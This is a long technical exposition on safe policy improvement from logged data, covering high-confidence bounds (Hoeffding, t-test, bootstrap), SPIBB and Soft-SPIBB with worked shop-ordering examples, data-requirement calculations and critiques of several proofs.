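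The t-test was conservative in these experiments because the rare values were high. It can be too lenient when the rare values are large losses. Consider a reorder rule that gains 0.04 in most weeks but loses 10 in one week out of 200. On average it is worse than the old rule by about 0.01 a week. There is a 13% chance that 400 independent weeks include none of the bad ones. The record would then show 400 identical gains with no spread, and the rule would pass the t-test. Resampling identical numbers wouldn't reveal the problem either. The rule would fail a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for losses that are possible but absent from the record.

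### The shop's verdict

For gains that always lie between −B and B, Huang and colleagues use a form of Hoeffding's inequality that, for a single comparison over m paths, gives the radius

B · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ).

The shop has B = 10, m = 400 and δ = 0.05. Since ln(40) is about 3.69, the radius is 10 × √(7.38/400), or about 1.36. The lower bound on the gain is 2.0 − 1.36 = 0.64, which is above zero, so the candidate passes.

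The formula contains 2/δ because it limits errors in both directions. Huang and colleagues also need an upper bound, which they use to choose among candidates that have already passed. A shop that needs only a lower bound could use 1/δ, which would reduce the radius to 1.22.

With 100 paths and the same average gain, the radius doubles to 2.72 and the lower bound falls to −0.72, so the shop would keep its old rule. The table shows how the verdict depends on the choice of bound, again assuming that the weekly gains have a standard deviation of 4. The last column gives the smallest number of paths at which an average gain of 2.0 would pass.

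| Bound | Guarantee | Lower bound, 400 paths | Lower bound, 100 paths | Paths needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | Exact | 0.64 | −0.72 | 185 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Exact | 1.03 | −0.83 | 155 |
| Student's t | Approximate | 1.67 | 1.34 | 13 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's at 400 paths but looser at 100, where the term for the range still dominates. The shop should pick one bound before it sees the results, since choosing the more favorable one afterwards gives two chances to wrongly pass a worse policy. The t-test would pass the candidate with 13 weeks of data, but that is far too little to justify assuming normality or to reveal a rare disaster.

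For Hoeffding's bound, the number of paths needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. An average gain of 1.0 would require 738 weeks. A better test could reduce the number of paths, but that number would still scale with the inverse square of the gain. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier*, for a related problem, that any rule that reliably distinguishes a small gain from an equally small loss needs evidence that grows at this rate.

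A good candidate can also fail through bad luck. If its true gain equals the radius, it passes only about half the time. Huang and colleagues therefore require the true gain to be at least twice the radius before they count on a candidate passing. For the shop's 400 weeks, that means a true gain of at least 2.72 a week.

### A fixed floor or an uncertain baseline

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares the candidate with a fixed floor. This suits an organisation that has promised a level of service, or one whose old policy has such a long record that its return is practically known. If the floor is itself an estimate of the old policy's return, as in the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, δ accounts for errors in the candidate's bound but not for errors in the floor.

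Treating the old rule's estimated cost as exact can make the test pass worse candidates much more often than intended. Each of the shop's rules has a weekly cost with a standard deviation of 10, so an average over 400 weeks has a standard error of 0.5. Suppose the shop estimates the old rule's cost from 400 weeks, then uses a different 400 weeks to run a t-test of the candidate against that estimate. The candidate passes if its average cost is at least 0.82 below the estimate. But both averages are uncertain, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.71. A candidate very slightly worse than the old rule would therefore pass about 12% of the time, more than twice the 5% the shop had accepted.

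A valid alternative is to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return and an upper bound on the old policy's, giving each half of δ. With t-tests, each bound is 0.98 from its estimate, so an estimated gain of 2.0 has a lower bound of only 0.03. Testing the weekly differences between the two policies on the same weeks gives a lower bound of 1.67.

The same approach works with importance sampling if the baseline generated the log. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a run's contribution to the estimated gain, (w − 1)R, is never below −1. The analyst can add 1 to each contribution, apply the truncation bound, and subtract 1 from the result. The failure probability then covers the whole comparison.

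### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested their procedure at δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, they gave it 50, 200, 900 or 5,000 recorded runs, with 100 trials at each size. The truncation bound needed the most data and the bootstrap needed the least. With 200 runs, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000 runs, all three versions found an optimal policy.

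They also repeated the procedure as new runs arrived, using about 900 runs of Mountain Car, 1,400 of a gridworld and 3,000 of a digital marketing task. In the gridworld, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 board in at most ten steps and loses a point for each step. In the marketing task, which is based on data from a large company, the policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a website. The bootstrap version certified improvements after as few as 50 runs.

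There were no wrong certificates in the gridworld or marketing trials, and the rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6% for every version. The marketing result is weak evidence because there were only ten trials. Low error rates are also easier to achieve when the old policy leaves plenty of room for improvement, as the gridworld's did by design, because a test can't wrongly certify a policy that is better. Candidates very close to the baseline would have been a harder check.

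Certifying a small gain takes far more data when the rewarded events are rare. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator built from another company's website data, where visitors clicked on about 0.38% of advertisements. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 advertisements and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. Raising the 95% lower bound to 0.077, just above the old policy's result, took 2 million runs. With 5 million, the bound reached 0.0803. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could realistically log this many runs, but a hospital could not.

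A better estimator can reduce the amount of data needed. In a marketing experiment in his dissertation, Thomas combined truncation with a normalised form of per-decision importance sampling. With 100,000 runs, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%.

Theocharous and colleagues found the same order on a bank's website data, which included 250,000 visits served by a random policy. The bootstrap gave the tightest of the three bounds, followed by the t-test and then truncation. Because the true return was unknown, they could not tell from this comparison whether the tighter bounds were correct.

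### How tests go wrong

*Dependent samples.* Most of the precision that overlapping paths appear to add is not real. If a team started a one-week path on every day of the shop's record, it would get almost 2,800 paths, and Hoeffding's formula would give a radius of about 0.51, which is too small. Weeks that don't overlap can also be related. If each week's gain has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous week's, and the correlation fades steadily as weeks get further apart, 400 weeks hold about as much information as 171 independent ones, fewer than the 185 the candidate needs.

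The shop can average its results over four-week blocks and treat the 100 blocks as independent, which is closer to the truth. The candidate then fails under Hoeffding's inequality, because a block average can still lie anywhere between −10 and 10 and the radius is 2.72. A t-test on the blocks is less strict because it uses the observed variation between block averages, which already reflects most of the correlation between weeks.

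*Tuning on the test data.* If a candidate narrowly fails and is then adjusted and tested again on the same data, its estimated gain is no longer unbiased, because the new candidate depends on the earlier test results. Huang and colleagues face this problem because their language model receives the replay scores of earlier candidates before it writes the next one. Their proof requires replay data that are fresh relative to all the information available when the model wrote the candidate. New simulations or blocks of data reserved in advance can provide this. Even with fresh data, the chance of at least one bad certificate in k rounds can reach kδ. The 2015 paper gave this figure as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

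A bound can be so loose that no candidate passes. If the shop could only be sure that weekly gains lie between −50 and 50, its radius would be 6.8. An average gain of 2.0 would then need 4,612 weeks of data to pass, or almost 89 years. The shop can't solve this by using the largest gain or loss in its record as B, because the rule with the rare loss of 10 would again look harmless. It could justify a narrower range from prices and shelf space, look for an estimator with less noise, or choose a candidate closer to the old rule. It could also accept an approximate bound, as long as it says so when reporting the result.

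Failing the test doesn't show that a candidate is worse. Zhu and colleagues use this distinction in AI agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Their method estimates each plan's gain over a reference behaviour, then subtracts allowances for errors in the model and in the estimate. If a gain remains, the plan replaces the reference. If none remains but the plan looks promising, it goes to further checks. On three tests of how well language models use software tools, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 92% of the time with this method, compared with 63% without the learned model and 51% when it always followed that model.

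## Changing the policy only where the data are plentiful

Unlike a pass-or-fail test, SPIBB can keep the well-supported part of a new policy and use the baseline for the rest. Laroche and colleagues named it Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping. ("Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline. It has nothing to do with the resampling method of the same name.)

The usual way to learn from logs is to estimate a model of the environment and compute the best policy for that model. If the log contains only one or two examples of an action and these went well by chance, the computed policy chooses that action. Copying the baseline where examples are scarce deals with this problem. A larger log doesn't reliably solve it, because it usually contains other actions that occur only once or twice.

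### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's probability for each action, and a threshold N∧.

1. Count how often each state-action pair (s, a) occurs in the log. Call this N(s, a).
2. Build an estimated model. The probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s is the share of the N(s, a) records in which s′ came next, and the reward is the average over those records.
3. Mark every pair with N(s, a) < N∧ as rare.
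4. Start with the baseline as the current policy π.
5. Compute Q̂(s, a), the return in the estimated model from taking a in s and following π afterwards.
6. In each state, give every rare action exactly its baseline probability. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest Q̂.
7. Make the result the new π, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the policy stops changing.

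Apart from the treatment of rare pairs, this is policy iteration, a standard way of solving a known MDP, and it takes about as long to run. Laroche and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy under the estimated model among all policies that copy the baseline on rare pairs. If N∧ = 0, no pairs are rare and the learner is unrestricted, while a very high N∧ makes every pair rare, so the result is the baseline.

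How much SPIBB can change the policy depends on how much the behaviour policy varied its actions. The shop's old rule always takes the same action in a given state, so its log shows only one action for each state. Every other action counts as rare and keeps its baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB would return the old rule unchanged. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with a hand-written baseline and solved it by making it choose at random 10% of the time. The shop can replay its recorded demand, so it doesn't need SPIBB. A shop whose orders affected demand would have to vary its orders before using SPIBB, as it would for importance sampling.

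### One state by hand

Suppose that such a shop has an ordering program that does vary its orders. With 10 units on the shelf, it places a small order with probability 0.5, a medium one with probability 0.3 and a large one with probability 0.2. The log contains 40 small, 25 medium and only 2 large orders from this state, because most of it was produced by an earlier rule that seldom placed large orders. The threshold N∧ is 10. The estimated values are savings compared with ordering nothing. Both large orders happened to come just before a heatwave.

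| Order | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | Unrestricted learning | SPIBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.5 | 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 25 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Large | 0.2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Without restrictions, the learned policy would always place a large order, based on two records. SPIBB keeps the probability of a large order at 0.2, adds the other two probabilities together, and assigns the total of 0.8 to the medium order.

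Let x be the true value of a large order, and suppose the other two estimates are correct. The baseline is then worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.2x, or 0.92 + 0.2x. The SPIBB policy is worth 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2x, or 1.12 + 0.2x. It is better than the baseline by 0.20 whatever x is, because both policies place large orders equally often. The unrestricted policy is worth x, so it is worse than the baseline whenever x is below 1.15.

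If large orders really are worth 3.0, always placing them would gain 1.48 over the baseline, but SPIBB's caution limits the gain to 0.20.

Laroche and colleagues call the original method Π_b-SPIBB. They also tested a variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. The variant works through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. It gives each rare action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-counted action, which takes all the remaining probability and leaves none for the actions after it. With the values in the table, both methods give the same result.

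If the two large orders had gone badly, with an estimated value of 0.2, the original would still give 0, 0.8 and 0.2, while Π≤b would give 0, 1 and 0. If the estimate is right, dropping the large orders raises the policy's value from 1.16 to 1.40. But the gain of Π≤b over the baseline is 0.48 − 0.2x, where x is the true value of large orders, which the log hardly covers. If those two records were bad luck and large orders are really worth 3.0, Π≤b does worse than the baseline by 0.12, while the original still gains 0.20.

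### The improvement theorem

Write Ĵ(π) for a policy's return in the estimated model and J(π) for its true return. The theorem for the original algorithm says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)] − 4εV_max / (1 − γ),

where

ε = √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ).

The allowance ζ is therefore the last term of the inequality minus the bracket.

The bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It can't be negative, because SPIBB picks the best policy under that model from a set that includes the baseline. A larger predicted improvement makes the guarantee stronger.

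ε limits the error in the estimated consequences of a well-counted action. It is inversely proportional to the square root of N∧, so quadrupling the threshold halves it. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor 2^|S| arises because the estimate has to be accurate for every set of possible next states, and |S| states form 2^|S| sets. Inside the logarithm this becomes a term proportional to |S|, so ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. It grows much more slowly with the number of actions.

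V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have, and 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon, a measure of how many steps ahead the policy has to account for. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps. For a fixed V_max, the possible loss grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the data that importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with it. Holding V_max fixed slightly favors SPIBB in this comparison because, as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* notes, V_max can itself be proportional to the horizon, which makes the possible loss grow quadratically.

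An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues is nearly the same, but uses the smallest count of any pair in the log instead of N∧. Even in small problems, some pair usually has a count of zero, which makes that bound useless. In SPIBB, the user chooses N∧. Raising it reduces ε but leaves fewer actions free to change, which reduces the improvement the model can predict. The experiments below used thresholds of about 10, at which SPIBB's theorem permits a loss larger than the whole range of returns. The next section calculates how much higher the threshold would have to be for the bound to be useful. The experiments therefore show how well the method works in practice, but do not test whether the bound is tight.

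### Why the errors on rare actions largely cancel

An exact formula for the difference between two policies, which Scholl and colleagues use in their own proof, shows where the protection comes from:

J(π) − J(π_b) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a [ π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ] Q_b(s, a).

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits that π makes to state s, and Q_b(s, a) is the true value of taking a in s and following the baseline afterwards. π and the baseline assign the same probability to a rare pair, so the square bracket is zero and the pair's unknown value has no effect. In the worked state, SPIBB moved a probability of 0.5 from small orders to medium ones. The gain there is half the difference between the values of those two actions, and the log contains 40 and 25 examples of them.

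The cancellation is incomplete because the value of a medium order depends on what happens afterwards, which may include rare actions. Laroche and colleagues deal with this by treating a well-counted action, together with any rare actions that follow it, as a single step that lasts until the policy next chooses a well-counted action. During that step, the new policy and the baseline behave identically. If the baseline collected the log, each record of the well-counted action also begins a recorded example of the step, so there are at least N∧ examples. The proof therefore doesn't require estimating the effect of any rare action by itself.

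The true and estimated returns of any policy that SPIBB may choose therefore differ by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Applying this limit to both the new policy and the baseline gives the 4 in the theorem. Laroche and colleagues suspect that half of this would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

The argument fails if a policy other than the baseline collected the log, because the recorded stretches would then contain rare actions in the wrong proportions. The theorem would not apply in the ordering example, where an earlier rule produced most of the records. It also does not apply to Π≤b, which can treat rare actions differently from the baseline.

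### Tests in small environments

Laroche and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent moves from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a return of 0.6, equivalent to arriving after about 10 steps. The baseline's return is 0.4, equivalent to about 18 steps.

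For each log size from 10 to 10,000 recorded runs, they generated a log, trained a policy on it with each method and calculated each policy's true return. They did this 100,000 times and reported both the average return and the average over the worst 1% of repetitions. The second figure matters more here because an organisation has only one log, and it may be an unlucky one.

Unrestricted learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from very large logs. Its average also didn't improve steadily as the log grew. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a few state-action pairs appeared in the log only once or twice, and the learner exploited the resulting errors. Π≤b stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of repetitions and was one of the two best methods on average. The original version did a little worse on average and was slightly unsafe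 when N∧ was low and the log had only 10 runs. Raising N∧ to 20 made both versions more cautious, but they still came close to the optimum with large logs.

The other method with a good average reduces the estimated reward of each action by κ/√N(s, a), which penalizes actions with few records the most. It worked well at κ = 0.003, although its worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline on small logs. At 0.004 or more it avoided the goal, and at 0.002 or less it behaved much like unrestricted learning. The comparison also included a t-test like the one Thomas and colleagues use, which was nearly safe but improved less. Laroche and colleagues had set its failure probability to 0.9, the best compromise they found, so the result is weak evidence of how SPIBB compares with a test at the usual 0.05.

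In another experiment, the baseline stayed the same, but the data came from a policy that chose every move at random. The theorem no longer applied, but both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods. They were not completely safe with 20 runs or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. Unrestricted learning did better than before because the log covered all actions more evenly, and it became safe at 100 runs.

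The original slightly outperformed Π≤b on these logs, which helps explain why Π≤b usually did better elsewhere. A reasonable baseline tends to choose good actions, so the actions that are rare in its log are often bad, and choosing them less often is usually right. In a random policy's log, rare actions are no more likely to be bad than common ones.

The next test used a new, randomly generated environment for each repetition, with 50 states, four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action. The baselines ranged from almost random to almost optimal.

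With a poor baseline, whose performance was one-tenth of the way from random to optimal, SPIBB restricted changes too much. Almost any change was an improvement, and unrestricted learning was better on average and safer. SPIBB caught up only on larger logs.

When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way from random to optimal performance, Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB versions safe in the worst 1% of repetitions, although Π≤b became slightly unsafe when N∧ was too low. Their standard was tolerant. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimum scores 1, they describe −0.5 as still good and as a loss that the theorem allows. For so strong a baseline, that loss is one-twentieth of the distance between random and optimal performance.

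Scholl and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 10,000 repetitions on random problems and on a task in which a boat must stay close to a waterfall without going over. Methods that restrict the policy, including SPIBB, did better in the worst 1% of repetitions when data were scarce, while methods that penalise uncertain actions did better on average. Among the restricting methods, the two original SPIBB algorithms did worst, and the best was a softer version that limits increases in the probability of uncertain actions but lets the policy reduce it freely. Like Π≤b, this version has no proof of safety.

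All these results depend on a well-chosen threshold. Scholl and colleagues selected 10 for the random problems and 7 for the boat by searching for the best performance in the test environments, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also used 10 because it gave the best compromise in experiments. An organisation with only a log can't run such a search. It could choose a threshold by judgement and then test the resulting policy on held-out data, which would restore a guarantee that the small threshold can't provide.

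### SPIBB with a neural network

Exact counts are useless when states are continuous, because the same state almost never occurs twice. SPIBB-DQN uses approximate counts instead. It adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to predict the value of each action.

DQN repeatedly adjusts the network's predictions towards a target. For a recorded transition with reward r and next state s′, the ordinary target is r plus γ times the highest predicted value in s′. SPIBB-DQN uses

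r + γ [ Σ_rare π_b(a|s′) Q(s′, a) + ( Σ_common π_b(a|s′) ) · max_common Q(s′, a) ],

where the labels indicate whether each sum or maximum covers the rare actions or the well-counted ones. If s′ were the state in the ordering example, the square bracket would be 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.72. Ordinary DQN would use 3.0, so the error from two lucky records would spread to the values of earlier states. With exact counts and a finite number of states, the new target leads to the same policy as the step-by-step algorithm.

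Laroche and colleagues tried this on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts, whose state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions. A flight scores between −1 and 10 depending on how close to a target corner the helicopter leaves the area, and −1 if it goes too fast. To count an action in a state, they took each record with the same action and added 1 minus the distance between its state and the current one, ignoring records more than 1 away. This measure suits tasks in which nearby states behave alike, but plain distance would be a poor guide for images or text.

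They trained 300 policies for each setting, using logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions. Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of its policies got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at every threshold from 1 upwards, but the worst 10% of its policies did so only at thresholds of 8 or more. The advantage was smaller when the helicopter's movements were less random, because the baseline then flew better and there was less to improve.

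The theorem doesn't cover approximate counts, so these results are evidence about one task and carry no guarantee. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the distance-based counts with the disagreement among several networks, which doesn't require a meaningful distance between states. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) still uses the simple count-and-copy rule, applying it to learning game strategies from shared records of play. It claims that the fallback guarantees performance no lower than the baseline's, but the theorem allows a loss of ζ.

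### When nobody has written the baseline down

If a clerk or a doctor made the decisions, the log doesn't contain the probabilities that SPIBB has to copy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* fills the gap with the observed frequencies,

π̂_b(a|s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of records from state s. States that never occur get equal probabilities for all actions.

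This estimates whatever policy produced the log, which may not be the one the organisation uses now. In the ordering example, the frequencies are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and SPIBB would change them to 0, 0.97 and 0.03. The guarantee would then compare the new policy with the mixture of old rules in the log, not with the current program.

The estimate weakens the guarantee in two ways. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ is a further risk that the user accepts, and the allowance grows by

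(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N ).

R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and N is the number of recorded runs. The number of individual records doesn't appear because records within a run depend on one another. A few very long runs may contain a million decisions and still give a poor estimate of which situations the old policy usually leads to.

Changing N∧ can't reduce this extra term. If it could, someone could take an empty log, pretend an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of doing at least as well as that policy.

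The term is very large for realistic logs. With 1,000 runs and δ′ = 0.025, the extra allowance is about 22 in a problem like the random ones above, with 50 states, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million runs. The proof also has an informal step, which treats the estimated baseline as if it had generated the log, on the grounds that the estimate fits the log better than the true baseline does. But the estimate depends on the log, while the original theorem assumes a baseline fixed in advance.

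In experiments on random problems with a strong baseline, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. This may be because errors in the estimate make the best action more likely in some states and less likely in others, and the learner can steer towards the states where the error helps. In the worst cases, SPIBB did noticeably worse with the estimated baseline when the logs were small, but about equally well once they contained around 100 runs.

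The helicopter task was harder. The experiment compared two estimates of the baseline, one from approximate counts and one from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions, using 1,000 logs of each size. The true baseline's average score was 2.27.

| Method | Policies better than the baseline, 3,000 transitions | Average score, 3,000 | Policies better than the baseline, 10,000 transitions | Average score, 10,000 | Score that 99% of policies exceed, 10,000 |
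| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, network estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, count estimate | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Penalty on rare actions | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double DQN, unrestricted | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With the smaller logs, more than 40% of the policies trained on an estimated baseline were worse than the true baseline, so the average of 2.29 would be a poor reason to deploy one. With 10,000 transitions and the network estimate, fewer than 3% of the policies were worse than the true baseline. The penalty method had a higher average than SPIBB with either estimate, but its worst policies were far worse.

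Estimating the baseline has since become common. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates it in all four of its test environments, with thresholds of only 3 or 7. It also points out that, where data are scarce, SPIBB copies the old policy's dangerous actions along with its good ones, a weakness that no threshold can fix.

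## How much data the count-based guarantee needs, and how to need less

Anyone who has chosen an allowance ζ can solve SPIBB's theorem for the threshold that it requires. Setting the theorem's error term, 4εV_max/(1 − γ), equal to ζ and leaving out any improvement that the model predicts gives

N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ).

### The count for a small grid

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6 and N∧ is about 32.8 million. The dataset would need that many examples of every action that the new policy may choose more or less often than the baseline. The published plots use values of N∧ from 5 to 20. The largest dataset in that experiment had 10,000 runs, or roughly 200,000 records for all states and actions together.

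Laroche and colleagues also give a formula with 8 in place of 32, which gives a required count of about 8.2 million. It applies to unrestricted learning when every state-action pair in the environment meets that count. SPIBB's error term is twice as large, which quadruples the count. They suspect that half of that term is enough, in which case SPIBB would also need only 8.2 million.

The 32.8 million is the product of four factors: the constant 32, 1/ζ² = 100, the squared horizon 1/(1 − γ)² = 400, and the logarithm, which is 25.6. The squared horizon is the largest factor. About two-thirds of the logarithm (17.3) comes from 2^|S|, and that share is higher in larger problems. In the grid, however, even a logarithm of 1 would leave a count of 1.28 million.

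A predicted improvement lowers the required count. If the estimated model predicts a gain of 0.2, which is the true difference between the grid's baseline and its best policy, the error term can be 0.3 and the count falls to 3.6 million. Certifying no loss (ζ = 0) would take 8.2 million.

With N∧ = 10 and no predicted improvement, the theorem's bound on the loss is 181. The baseline's return is 0.4 and a policy that never reaches the goal has a return of 0, so no policy could lose more than 0.4. N∧ would have to be about 2 million for the bound to fall below 0.4.

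Scholl and colleagues did this calculation for Wet Chicken, the task with the boat and the waterfall, which has 25 states and 5 actions. They accepted a loss of 8 from a baseline worth 29.5, although choosing every action at random is worth 20.7. SPIBB still needed a threshold of 1,832,114, so they left it out of their comparison of guarantees. (Their printed formula omits the square on V_max, but the result includes it.)

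The theorem still holds at N∧ = 10, a threshold chosen by experiment, but its guarantee is too weak to rule out any level of performance. The evidence for the policy therefore comes from the simulations alone, and an organisation can rely on it only as far as its own problem resembles the simulated environments.

### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no questions

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor 2^|S| by splitting each action's outcome into a sequence of steps, each with only two possible results.

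Suppose the log contains 40 small orders from one state. The next morning's stock was low 20 times, medium 10 times, high 6 times and zero 4 times. The first question is whether the stock was low, and the answer was yes in 20 of the 40 cases. The second is whether it was medium, which was true in 10 of the remaining 20. The third is whether it was high, which was true in 6 of the remaining 10. High stock means answering no, no and yes, so its estimated probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, the same as 6/40.

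Each question becomes an extra state with a single action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The chain is needed only for the proof. An organisation runs SPIBB exactly as before and puts a different logarithm in the formula:

N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ ).

The extra states make the problem larger, but their number appears only inside the logarithm. The required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The old formula is better only when there are few states and many actions.

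A second version also replaces the general-purpose error bound with an interval calculated from the beta distribution, which describes what a series of yes-or-no results implies about an unknown probability. The calculation starts from a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely. N∧ has no closed formula, so a computer has to search for the smallest value that works.

The table applies each formula to problems with 4 actions and the grid's other settings.

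| Bound | 25 states | 100 states | 1,000 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted learning, every pair meets the count | 8.2 million | 25 million | 226 million |
| SPIBB, original | 32.8 million | 101 million | 903 million |
| SPIBB, two successors | 18.3 million | 21.8 million | 27.7 million |
| SPIBB, two successors and beta intervals | 13.3 million | 16.8 million | 22.5 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues report that the two-successor bound reduces the required count by a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5 at that size and reach 10 at about 250 states. They acknowledge that more than 10 million examples per pair is infeasible.

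To measure the savings, they therefore started from an ordinary tuned threshold, calculated the loss that the original theorem allows at that threshold, and found the lower thresholds at which the new bounds allow the same loss. On the grid, the two-successor bound lowers a threshold of 100 to 56. They ran SPIBB with each threshold 1,000 times per log size on the grid, Wet Chicken and a 376-state resource-gathering task. On the grid, the version with beta intervals needed about half as much data as the original to start beating the baseline. On all three tasks, the savings in total log size roughly matched the reductions in the threshold.

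These experiments show that SPIBB can work well with a lower threshold, but a lower threshold always lets the policy change sooner. They do not test the guarantee, because the losses it allows are too large to be useful.

The proof must also cover steps with few records. In the stock example, the order has 40 records but the last question has only 10 answers, so a pair can meet the threshold even when parts of its chain do not. SPIBB's original proof merges rare steps with the well-counted action before them, but a merged step can again end in many different states. An organisation should check how the new proof handles this case before putting the smaller count in a certificate.

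### A budget instead of a cut-off

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB treats an action with 9 records as unknown and one with 10 as fully known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces this cut-off with a budget for each state. The new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ϵ,

where ϵ is the budget and e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about an action. One of the paper's two measures is √( (2/N(s, a)) · ln(2|S||A|/δ) ), so changing the probability of an action with 100 records costs a tenth as much as changing that of an action with one.

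In the ordering example, small, medium and large orders had 40, 25 and 2 records and estimated values of 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let e be 1/√N. SPIBB moved a probability of 0.5 from small to medium orders, which would use a budget of 0.179. With the same budget, Soft-SPIBB moves 0.207 from small to large orders, because their higher estimated value outweighs their larger e. The estimated gain rises from 0.20 to 0.41. SPIBB's true gain did not depend on x, the true value of a large order, but Soft-SPIBB's is 0.207 × (x − 1), so its policy is worse than the baseline if x is below 1.

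Even so, the method's faster, approximate version beat SPIBB in simulations on random problems with a strong baseline, both on average and in the worst 1% of repetitions. It was also less sensitive to its setting on the simulated helicopter task.

The problem was in the proof. Its main theorem assumes that uncertainty grows little from one step to the next. On average, the next state-action pair may be at most κ times as uncertain as the current one, for some κ below 1/γ (1.053 when γ = 0.95).

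Scholl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a state's only action leads to n different end states with equal probability. If the log contains N examples of the action, each end state has about N/n. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so it grows by a factor of √n in one step. With only two end states, the factor is 1.41, well above the limit. Most real problems branch like this, and more records do not help because they are divided among the end states in the same way. Scholl and colleagues also tested the random problems from the original paper and found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

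A second theorem in the original paper avoids this assumption but requires the new policy to be *advantageous*, meaning that in every state, taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the baseline has an average value at least as high as following the baseline throughout. The algorithms did not enforce this condition when run for more than one round of improvement. The proof also applied Hoeffding's inequality to values calculated from an estimated model, which are not averages of independent results.

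The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, corrects both problems. It enforces the condition in every state, and it estimates each action's value by averaging the returns that followed that action in the log. If those returns are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

ϵ G_max / (1 − γ),

where G_max is the largest absolute value of any single return. The proof splits the difference between the policies in two. One part is the predicted change in value, which the advantageous condition keeps from being negative. The other is the estimation error, which the budget limits to ϵG_max per visit, and there are at most 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits.

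In performance tests by Scholl and colleagues, the repaired algorithm did almost as well as the original Soft-SPIBB. Both algorithms used δ = 1, with a budget of 2 in the random problems and 1 in Wet Chicken. At δ = 1 the guarantee holds with probability at least zero, so it provides no assurance.

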